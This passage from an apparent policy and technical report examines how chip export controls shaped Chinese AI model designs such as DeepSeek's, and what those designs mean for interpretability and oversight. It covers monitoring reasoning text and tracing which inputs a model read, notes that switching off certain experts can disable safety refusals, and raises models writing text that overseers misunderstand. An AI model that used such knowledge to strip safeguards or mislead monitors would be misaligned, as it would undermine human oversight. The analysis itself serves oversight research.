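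Scores for automatic descriptions of experts depend heavily on the test. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts, but the same method scored only 0.38 and 0.31 on the two models tested by Lasy and colleagues. A program that always answered yes would score 0.67 on the earlier test, which had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but 0.26 on the later one, where 15 of every 100 examples were positive. Lasy and colleagues' own method reached 0.49 and 0.60, which is useful but far from a full account of the router's choices.

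Load balancing may be one reason for the mixture. Lasy and colleagues argue that when a training batch covers few subjects, a penalty for using experts unevenly forces the router to spread each subject across many of them. DeepSeek's bias method lets individual texts use experts unevenly. If the argument is right, DeepSeek's experts should be easier to interpret, but these experiments did not compare balancing methods.

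In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) give reasons to doubt that an overseer could monitor a model simply by recording which experts it uses. They ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by many different models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same writer. The experts used to read a prompt also did not predict which ones the model would use for its answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon used the same experts until the model began to write.

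### Do the tools for dense models still work?

Sparse autoencoders work on MoE models with little change. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used the same training procedure for five dense models and two MoE models. To capture finer detail in the MoE models, the team also released autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions, compared with 16 times for the dense models. Larger autoencoders take more compute to train.

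The method also works at DeepSeek's scale. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, the American company Goodfire describes training two sparse autoencoders on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire says that steering R1 required new insights, but attributes this to R1 being a reasoning model, not to its mixture-of-experts design.

A tool designed for MoE can reproduce the experts' outputs more accurately. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each expert in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of features and used only the dictionaries of the active experts. These dictionaries reproduced 51.8 per cent of the variation in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1 per cent for a set with the same number of features assigned without regard to which expert was running. Randomly pairing experts with dictionaries lowered the figure to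 38.7 per cent. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people could understand the features better, and their method trained no faster.

### Which text did the model read?

Researchers often inspect a model's attention weights to see which text it relied on for an answer. They can still do this with multi-head latent attention (MLA), because anyone with the model's parameters can rebuild each head's keys from the stored vectors and calculate the same attention weights.

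Sparse attention makes it easier to tell which earlier parts of a text a layer read when the model wrote a particular word. In ordinary attention, nearly every earlier token gets at least a little weight. A layer with compressed sparse attention gives a weight of exactly zero to anything its indexer did not select. In DeepSeek's V4-Pro, such a layer selects only about 0.4 per cent of the entries for a million-token text. If an agent had a confidential email in its context, a log of these selections would show whether such a layer read the email for a given word.

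The log would not rule out that the email influenced the answer. V4-Pro's heavily compressed layers process the whole text, and the model's representations of other parts of the text may contain information from the email. A selected entry may also have little effect on the answer.

Merging hides more because different blocks can produce the same number. In the earlier example, a block with the values 5, 1, 2 and 3 merged into 4.1. A block of four tokens that all have the value 4.1 gives the same result, so later steps cannot use this number to distinguish the two blocks. With 128 tokens per entry, an attention weight shows that a passage mattered but not which word in it. Researchers could also trace the merging weights, but each entry has 128 × 512 = 65,536 of them.

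DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache but should be easier to trace, because it merges at most two tokens and makes only about eight selections for each new token. These comparisons are based on the models' designs, not on tests of how well people can trace what the models read.

Making a model state what it will read can also reduce how much text it attends to. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that divides long texts into numbered sections of about 2,000 tokens. The model writes in its reasoning which sections it needs, and the software blocks the others until the model asks for the whole text again. Across 15 tasks, Gemma-4-31B read 45.8 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points, while Qwen-3.6-27B read 19.6 per cent fewer and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

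Such a record is coarser than an indexer's log, but a person can read it and often see why the model selected a section. An important limit for oversight is that the models did not follow the protocol in the separate thinking section that reasoning models write before an answer, so Ho and colleagues switched that section off.

### Longer written reasoning

Small caches reduce the memory needed for long reasoning. V4-Pro can store about 14 times as many tokens of reasoning as V3 in the same amount of memory. *DeepSeek-V4* lists longer reasoning as one purpose of its more efficient attention.

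More text does not always give an overseer more information. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and traced the model's expressions of hesitation to 2.4 per cent of the features that described what this training had changed. Removing those features shortened the answers, often without making them less accurate. Some of the visible reasoning was therefore unnecessary for the result, at least in this small model.

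Written reasoning is still useful for overseeing DeepSeek's models. Within each model, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token. A calculation that needs more than V3's 61 layers in sequence therefore has to pass through written text, which an overseer can read, though it may be misleading or incomplete. MoE, MLA and sparse attention do not change this.

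Other designs would remove the readable reasoning text. A model can feed its final vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token, or run the same layers several times before it writes anything. A token from a vocabulary of about 129,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers can hold 114,688 bits. The model could therefore pass on much more information at each step, but nobody could read it directly.

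Scarce compute does not clearly favour these designs. Feeding back a vector takes almost as much calculation as producing a token, so it saves compute only if the model needs fewer steps. Running 61 layers twice gives the depth of 122 layers without using more memory for parameters, but it doubles the calculation. That might suit a lab short of memory, but not one that relies on H20s, which calculate slowly.

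Training uses chips more efficiently when a model reasons in written text than when it reasons in vectors fed back into it, because it can process all the tokens of an existing text together but must compute each vector before starting the next step. This advantage is smaller when a model learns by trial and error, because it then generates its reasoning step by step anyway. Distillation through an ordinary text service also needs written outputs, and efficient caches further favour text by reducing the computing resources it needs. On balance, a chip shortage probably favours written reasoning slightly, though this conclusion rests on estimates of resource use, not on a comparison of trained models.

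### Design and open release

Much of what outsiders know about these models depends on whether the developer released the weights, not on the design. Google's Gemini 1.5 is an MoE model, but outsiders can't examine its experts because Google has not published the weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, so anyone with enough hardware can study it. Nearly all the large-model experiments described here used models with open weights, including American ones such as gpt-oss and OLMoE.

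MoE makes this access harder to use, because a researcher has to keep all the experts in memory. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 for this reason. Goodfire notes in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* that most independent researchers would have difficulty running R1, so the company also published databases of text that activates each feature. Research on experts therefore mostly uses much smaller models.

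Open release also takes control away from the developer, whether or not the model is dense. A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor requests, block users and withdraw the model. It cannot do any of this for copies that people have downloaded, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A model's design can affect how easily someone can remove its safeguards. Lasy and colleagues cite research in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. Herbst and colleagues warn that knowing which expert does what could help people bypass safety behavior. Only the developer can make such a change to a closed model, but anyone can use this knowledge on an open one, whether to strengthen the safeguards or remove them.

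## Can a government choose the direction in which chip limits push model design?

Some designs that save compute make a model easier to check, and others make it harder. A government that controls the supply of chips might want to use that power to favour models that are easier to oversee. The common lesson from the Chinese case is that it can't. As an argument, the lesson has four steps:

1. The export controls changed what was scarce in China.
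2. The scarcity changed how Chinese developers designed their models.
3. American officials neither intended that change nor controlled it.
4. A government can therefore make designs change, but cannot choose how they change.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. If officials never tried to influence model design, the case can't show that they would have failed.

The controls made chips scarce, but the scarce property kept changing, from the speed of links between chips in 2022 to calculation speed in 2023 and memory in 2024. The scarcity eased in early 2026, when a new policy let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the H200 was about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip they could legally buy, and that the policy let them plan further ahead. Ten months later, Nvidia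 had stopped shipping the H200. Developers need many months to design and train a large model, so a limit that changes every year gives them little reason to build around any one property.

The evidence that chip scarcity changed the design of Chinese models is mixed. Mixture-of-experts would almost certainly have spread in China anyway, but StepFun did fit its attention method to weaker chips. Economic theory gives a more general reason to expect an effect.

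### What the theory of induced innovation predicts

The British economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation.

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of compute to train a model. It can hire research teams for $10 million each, and each team finds a way to halve the compute needed. The table shows the total cost of compute and research at two compute prices.

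| Research teams | Compute needed (units) | Total cost at $300,000 per unit | Total cost at $600,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $30 million | $60 million |
| 1 | 50 | $25 million | $40 million |
| 2 | 25 | $27.5 million | $35 million |
| 3 | 12.5 | $33.75 million | $37.5 million |

At the lower price, the laboratory does best with one team. If export controls double the price, it does best with two teams and uses 25 units instead of 50. A quota has a similar effect, since a laboratory that can't get more than 25 units needs two teams whatever the price.

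The table does not depend on how the teams save compute. One team could use smaller experts and the other 8-bit numbers, or both could improve their training text. Someone who knew all the prices could predict that the laboratory would save compute, but not which method it would use.

The prediction also fails if the laboratory has a cheap substitute. If it can rent the same chips abroad for $350,000 per unit, one team costs $27.5 million in total and two cost $28.75 million, so the laboratory stays with one team and the controls don't affect its methods.

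Acemoglu (2002) describes two forces that affect which inputs inventors try to improve. The price effect encourages inventions that save scarce inputs. The market-size effect encourages inventions that use abundant inputs, because an invention pays more when more people can use it. Software for the H100, for example, has customers all over the world.

Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to researchers, and laboratories respond by using 5 per cent less compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 0.5. According to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), scarcity of an input directs invention toward saving it when the elasticity is below one. The elasticity between compute and AI researchers is uncertain.

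Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* makes the price-effect argument about DeepSeek, whose engineers looked for efficient training methods because they could not count on buying ever more chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) objects that American companies also keep improving efficiency and that scarce compute limits experiments. The example can include the second objection if each team needs 20 units of compute for its experiments, which brings the cost of a team to $22 million at the higher price. The laboratory then does best with one team instead of two, because the shortage raises the cost of finding ways to save compute as well as the value of saving it.

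### Two earlier restrictions

Alfaro and colleagues tested the theory on rare earths, metals used in magnets, lighting and many other products. China had a near-monopoly on them in 2010, when it tightened its export limits after a territorial dispute with Japan. Prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years.

Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently surged, rising more than patents overall. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths did not shrink. For each additional standard deviation of dependence, an industry's annual export growth rose by 0.35 percentage points more after 2010 than before.

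The restriction led companies to save rare earths, but they chose how. Some used less, while others developed products that needed none, which Alfaro and colleagues count as an extreme form of saving. The pressure on Chinese AI developers was probably weaker, at least in the first year, because they faced nothing like a tenfold price rise while they could still buy H800s.

A closer precedent is a 2007 US rule restricting sales to China of civilian products with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 restricted product types with companies that had imported none of those but some of the 18 types that officials removed from the draft list. Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to their earlier average. The affected companies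 raised research spending by 49.1 per cent, and their patent applications rose by 65.1 per cent in technologies related to the restricted products and by 41.6 per cent in other fields.

The companies' response was therefore much broader than the restriction. Their Chinese suppliers responded more narrowly, more than quadrupling their patent applications related to the restricted products. The most predictable result of the rule was invention in the technologies that Washington wanted to keep from China. Patent counts are a rough measure of useful invention, and officials did not choose the 18 exempt types at random, but the comparison is much stronger evidence of causation than anything available on DeepSeek.

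### What officials wanted

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI and supercomputers for purposes such as weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. Its explanation did not address how Chinese developers should build AI.

Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had set out the strategy behind such controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also described export controls as a way to impose costs on adversaries, citing the restrictions on Russia. He listed algorithmic design beside hardware and data as a source of progress, but expressed no preference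 among methods.

Officials expected people to adapt to the rules. In October 2023 the Bureau added the limit on performance density to prevent what it called technical workarounds. Companies and others who commented on the first rule had warned that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts from their products, and that Chinese users could rent computing power in other countries. The Bureau shared the concern about renting but did not restrict renting until November 2026. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo criticized Nvidia for redesigning its chips around the rule. These concerns were all about people who make, sell or use chips, not about model design.

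There is therefore good evidence that officials did not intend the new designs. Their public statements may have left out private aims, but they had little apparent reason to hide a preference for one kind of neural network. They did have some control over the change, because they chose which chip properties to restrict.

### Who predicted more efficient models?

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* summarizes critics' argument that under the 2022 controls, Chinese chip companies would win the customers Nvidia lost and use the revenue to catch up. Liu and colleagues report that critics of the 2007 rule had expected it to drive adaptation and innovation in China. Two weeks before DeepSeek released V3, the Washington research institute CNAS (2024) wrote that developers would need less and less hardware to build a model with a given dangerous capability, because chips and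 algorithms keep improving.

None of these forecasts named a design, but a well-informed observer could have made a fairly good list of likely designs in October 2022. Google had used mixture-of-experts (MoE) in 2017 because compute was scarce, and multi-query attention and sparse attention dated from 2019. An observer who also knew the theory of induced innovation would have had good reason to expect MoE models and smaller caches from China. The list would not have included multi-head latent attention (MLA), which nobody had published yet.

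### A rule that did choose a design

American limits on encryption in the 1990s had a much more specific effect. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export software only if it used short keys. The usual limits were 40 bits for the secret key that scrambles the data and 512 bits for the RSA key that protects the exchange of secrets. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, so a computer testing a million per second can try them all in about 13 days.

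Netscape, the company behind the first widely used system for secure web connections, made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a version with weak encryption for everyone else. Websites had to work with both, so servers everywhere, including in the United States, supported the weak keys. The United States lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000, but programmers left the weak options in much of the software.

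In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these leftovers. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages to make them use export-strength keys. By then, breaking a 512-bit RSA key took only hours on rented computers, so the attacker could read or change the traffic even though both sides supported strong encryption. The National Security Agency's website was vulnerable to FREAK.

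The government got the design it asked for because the rule specified a feature of the product. The chip rules restrict an input and leave the product to the developer, which explains much of the difference. But the government could not confine the weak design to other countries or remove it when the policy ended. A 1996 National Academies study, quoted by Liu and colleagues, had also warned the government that such controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition".

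Weak encryption survived because new programs had to communicate with old ones. AI models don't have this problem to the same degree, because a developer can change the architecture with each new model. But free software for running models favours V3's structure, so a design partly shaped by a chip limit could also outlast that limit.

### What deliberate steering would require

To steer model design through chip limits, a government would have to find a hardware property it can restrict to make the design it wants cheaper to use than the alternatives. Developers must have no cheap substitute for that property, and the government must be able to enforce the limit.

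The 2022 limit on links between chips had little effect on design because DeepSeek could compensate with software and because the slower network between servers was the same as on H100 clusters. The H20 came closer to steering design, since its low calculation speed clearly favours StepFun's attention method over MLA. But DeepSeek kept MLA, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad for training.

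The target country's government can also influence the direction. Jin and colleagues note that China's 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) made open-source software part of national digital strategy, and that a 2025 policy called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. They argue that restrictions make open models more valuable to China because anyone can run and adapt them without foreign permission. If so, the US restrictions strengthened a policy China had already chosen.

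Enforcement is also difficult. CNAS pointed out in 2024 that the Commerce Department could not reliably tell who held a chip after export, so it applied the controls regardless of user or purpose. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes building the controls into the hardware. Chips could verify their location, measure their use or require a licence to keep working. Sellers could also supply chips in fixed sets with little bandwidth to the outside, to prevent unauthorized training.

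### Capping traffic between groups of chips

A fixed set is a small group of chips with fast links to one another and only a slow connection to anything else. Researchers proposed it in 2024 as a way to allow inference but block large training runs. It relies on a large difference in traffic between the two. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this difference for DeepSeek-R1.

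In training, several copies of a model process different text and have to combine their corrections after every step. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the corrections take up 1.34 terabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds and each copy both sends and receives this amount, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes per second. In inference, copies of the model don't need to communicate. A group of 72 chips that generates 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, at two bytes per token, sends

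72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second,

which is almost 200,000 times less.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100s in two servers. Training two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Generating text took about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images took up to 700 kilobytes per second. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which is not far above the peak for image generation. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds that limit, so operators would need an exception.

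The 2022 US rule allowed each chip almost 600 gigabytes per second, about 600,000 times as much as this limit. The small effect of the H800's slower links is therefore poor evidence of what a strict cap would do.

### Training with little communication

Researchers have been looking for ways to train models over slow connections, which could defeat such a cap. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, from 2023. Each group of chips starts with the same parameters and trains separately for perhaps a hundred steps or more. The groups then average their changes to each parameter and use the result to make a common correction. If a parameter starts at 1.0 and two groups move it to 0.8 and 0.9, the average change is −0.15, so in the simplest version both groups continue from 0.85.

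Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

A hard cap would slow this run but not prevent it. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 28 hours. The ordinary run sent its 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, which takes 1.4 hours, so the cap would make training take roughly 20 times as long. The cap is much more effective against a model of R1's size. A single exchange of 1.34 terabytes would take 15.5 days, so only three would fit in a run as long as V3's 54 days. Storing the corrections in 4 bits instead of 16 would shorten each exchange to about four days, which is still far too slow for normal training. Better methods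 could change this, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider further progress in distributed training a serious threat to the cap.

The size of the fixed set matters just as much. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, eight H100s would need about 37 years to perform as many operations as V3's training took, while 256 H100s would need 14 months. DeepSeek uses at least 320 chips to generate text with V3. To let companies run such a model efficiently, a government would have to allow sets large enough to train one, though slowly.

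The test had other weaknesses. The monitor was software on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify the readings. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, consists mostly of generating text and may need too little communication for a cap to stop it. In a related criticism, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that export controls and many AI laws assume developers improve models mainly through ever larger initial training runs. If improvements come instead from letting a model reason for longer, a cap that permits inference would not prevent them.

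### Would a cap favour models that are easier to oversee?

These proposals are meant to stop or detect training, but a bandwidth cap would have the side effect of changing which model designs run efficiently, and this could help oversight. Models that work on a task together can exchange either text, which people can read, or internal vectors, which they can't. A token takes about two bytes, while a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers takes 14,336 bytes, so a link limited to 1 megabyte per second can carry 500,000 tokens per second but only about 70 vectors. If each model ran on its own fixed set of chips, developers would have a strong reason to make the models communicate in text, and an inspector could record all of it at the boundary of each set.

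This advantage applies only to communication between sets. A single model could still reason in vectors inside its own set, where the cap has no effect. Models could also learn to write text that people misunderstand, and a developer could compress the vectors.

A cap would also put pressure on other parts of the design, and the developer would again choose how to save the resource the government had made scarce. If a set had only eight H800s, V3 would not fit at one byte per parameter. The developer could build a smaller model or use fewer experts. It could also store each parameter in 4 bits, which would halve the memory V3 needs and let it fit. None of these changes makes a model easier to understand.

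A government can more directly influence companies under its own authority by requiring that their models reason in readable text, just as the encryption rules specified key length. Developers might still find ways to meet the letter of such a rule, but saving memory would not be one of them. A cap built into chips makes more sense when a government supplies the hardware but has no authority over the developer. This is the case with Chinese laboratories, but they can increasingly buy from Huawei instead.
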